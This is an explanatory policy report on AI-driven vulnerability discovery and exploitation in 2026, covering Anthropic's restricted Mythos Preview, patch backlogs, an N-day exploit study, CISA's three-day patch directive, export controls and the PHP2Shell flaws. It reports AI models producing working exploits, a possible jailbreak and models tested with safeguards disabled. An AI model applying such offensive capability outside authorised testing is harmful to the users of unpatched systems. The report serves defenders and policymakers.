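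Rival models limit how long any restriction can work. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, ordinary progress would bring other models to its level by about November. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face by chaining at least three previously unknown flaws (Epoch AI, 2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's case for restriction, since the company promised only a head start.

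Defenders' record of using that time for repairs is mixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated serious and judged about 91% of them genuine, but only 62% both genuine and serious.

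The gap between reported and fixed findings had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 217 were marked "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

VulnCheck's count of 217 is too low to include every flaw the model helped to fix, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers made without an advisory. Large vendors with paid staff have disclosed far more flaws than before. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 disclosures of serious flaws by 21 organisations in July, about five times the record before Mythos Preview, though some of the increase may come from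 greater interest in looking for flaws.

Repair work is scarcest where volunteers maintain the code. Anthropic originally committed 25 times as much to model use as to donations for open-source security. Partners can use the model to write patches, but credits do not pay maintainers to review them. Anthropic began working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort reports, and said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. Until that happens, many of the flaws it has found remain open to attackers whose own models also find them.

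## How governments combined the two responses, June to December 2026

On 8 June 2026 Anthropic published evidence that its restricted model was also unusually good at attacking flaws that were already public. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models recent security patches and asked them to attack the unpatched versions of the software.

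The Firefox test used 18 patches for the part of the browser that runs web page code. Each model could see what the patch changed but had no internet access. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the patched one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. It then had to read a secret file that it should not have been able to access. The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The model had to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control of the machine.

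| Test | Model | Flaws it could trigger | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Firefox patches | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| 18 Firefox patches | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 21 Windows patches | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| 21 Windows patches | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested with its safeguards switched off, was the best public model in the study. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. In 2020, the security company Mandiant reported that 16 of the 25 n-days it analyzed had taken a month or more to exploit.

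An attacker would still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test also covered only part of the browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that defenders must install patches faster. But the software's maker causes some of the delay. Mozilla puts a fix into its public code before it ships the update, and for these patches the median wait was 19 days. Mythos Preview could have produced an exploit about 18 days before anyone could install the repaired Firefox 148. A patch deadline has no effect in that period, because users have no update to install. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. On Windows, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines, and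 forces a restart only on day 11.

The results also support restriction. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have exploited 16 of the 39 flaws, while one with only Opus 4.8 could have exploited two. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore protected people from zero-days and also gave slow patchers more time for as long as its lead lasted.

### The June executive order

Six days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order covering both responses. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

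To help weak defenders, the order directed CISA to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools could include the strongest AI models "where appropriate". The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse that AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. It would keep them from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm the flaws they found and decide which to fix first.

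The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which new models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could choose those partners together with officials. Under Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber, the companies had chosen the partners themselves. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

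CISA issued its new patching directive within the 30 days allowed. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates work and does not direct companies to fix flaws. The administration had not said which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. That is a serious gap because a central store of unpatched flaws would attract spies, as critics of the EU's reporting rules had warned. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

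The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027, and that nobody had explained how the government would pay for expanded tools for states and towns. Budget officials had to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI that detects flaws, but this does little for organisations that struggle to install fixes.

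OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, for defenders with few resources (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). That matches the four-year budget of the federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, but a town cannot use subsidised model access to pay a technician. In October the White House left CISA out of a new AI task force, even though the June order had relied on CISA to reach small defenders (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

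### Three days to patch

CISA's directive of 10 June, *BOD 26-04* (2026), replaces a single deadline for known exploited flaws with one that depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

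CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, so each agency only has to answer the first. Agencies must also label every system they expose to the internet and confirm their public addresses to CISA each quarter. With such a list, Equifax might have found the application it missed.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four tests. It must also check whether someone broke in before the repair, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies have 14 days to fix many other flaws and up to two months for the least serious. Some flaws can wait for the next system upgrade. An agency that cannot patch in time may disable the system or take it off the internet.

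Suppose attackers have an exploit 12 hours after a patch comes out and an agency always patches on the last day allowed. A two-week deadline would leave its systems open to attack for 13.5 days. A three-day deadline would cut that by about four fifths, to 2.5 days, but an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could still use the exploit during that time.

Like its predecessors, the directive binds civilian federal agencies. It does not directly bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory by 7 December. For everyone else, including the hospitals and utilities named in the executive order, the directive is only advice.

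Tod Beardsley, who once ran the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would probably come up often and that he doubted whether more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CISA expects agencies to find the time by postponing minor repairs. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for an upgrade. One agency is weak evidence, and Verizon's median of 43 days to repair a KEV flaw suggests that many organisations are far from that pace. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so it is too early to know whether Beardsley or CISA is right.

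### Export controls and the licensing dispute

The government's next step was much harsher than anything in the executive order. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. It cited a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. An article in Lawfare recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time. This was the first time the United States had used export controls on an AI model, rather than on the chips used to train one.

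Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a "fragile truce". Defenders, like all other users, had been without the models for 19 days. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Withdrawing an American model still slows attackers down if freely available models are much worse at writing exploits, but it mainly hurts people who obey the law if those models are nearly as good.

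OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that a company that has watched the government force a rival's products off the market is likely to treat a request as an order, even if the programme is officially voluntary. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish enemies.

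Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. He wants public rules, disclosure and court review. His think tank leans left, but in June the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as involuntary licensing.

The administration can answer that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and that both companies were able to sell their models within weeks. There is also a reasonable case for acting quickly if a jailbreak would let the public use a model's hacking skills. But the legal basis was weak. An essay for the Harvard Law Review found no single set of legal powers that directly supported the directive to Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued that month that the government should have the power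 to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. In Rozenshtein's view, the letter Anthropic received set no standard.

The government's approach can fairly be called licensing in practice, because it decided when two leading companies could offer their strongest models to the public. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but none has become law.

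### The PHP flaws as a test of both policies

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency patches for two memory-safety flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on almost any server using PHP.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays many of PHP's developers, traces the discovery of one of the flaws to a 2024 security audit. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software, commissioned the audit, but *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (PHP Foundation, 2025) notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) explains why a fix did not follow. Each option risked breaking existing websites, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes on developers of many add-ons.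 Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. The few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work, and the security team needed consensus, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

Funding for security staff came late. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team in May, with a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. After the October emergency, the foundation also changed its procedures so that its leaders would learn of stalled repairs much sooner.

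AI-assisted research ended the delay when the security company Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, after an OpenAI-funded audit using the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Google's Wiz team found them independently some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Restricting Mythos Preview would therefore not have stopped a skilled attacker from finding these flaws. Defenders had the advantage because they were paid to look for the flaws and did so in time. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA had seen no attacks when the patches came out.

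The developers had 71 days between Calif's report and the release, but news of the flaws leaked in the last two. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The foundation says that another company, Chainguard, then broke the agreed embargo by publishing software that contained the fix. The developers released the patches a day early. Before then, British and EU cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline because they had no patch to install. At least four organisations had found the flaws, and distributors had received the fix in advance. If AI helps many teams find the same flaw within weeks, flaws will probably become harder to keep secret for long.

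Attackers took longer to exploit the PHP flaws than Anthropic's tests might suggest. Two security companies announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by 25 October, four days after the patch (Greig 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). Researchers had confirmed successful attacks by 27 October (Jones 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*).

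CISA urged everyone to patch on 21 October, but it set no deadline for federal agencies until 26 October, when it added the flaws to the KEV catalogue and gave them until 29 October. If those three days had started with the patch, agencies would have finished by 24 October, before the experts' exploits. The actual deadline fell two days after researchers had confirmed successful attacks. A short deadline loses much of its value if it starts only when there is evidence of attacks. CISA could also have acted sooner, because Cloudflare had reported attempts on the day of the release.

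The order also covered only a small part of the problem. The company Censys counted 42 million PHP services on the internet, of which just over 10 million had the patch by 27 October. At that pace, the unpatched number would halve about every 15 days. Verizon's first-week figures for KEV flaws roughly fit a faster halving time of 10 days.

Many of the remaining servers cannot get the patch because PHP's developers support only version 8.2 and later. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) reported a version that no longer receives fixes. Cisco's Talos security team estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

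For a server running unsupported software, a deadline helps only if it forces the owner to upgrade or disconnect it. Finding the flaw earlier would not have produced a fix for the old version. A firewall may block attacks for a while, but a lasting repair means moving the website to a supported version, which can require rewriting old code. A small hospital or town would have to pay skilled workers to do this, and the June order set aside no money for it.
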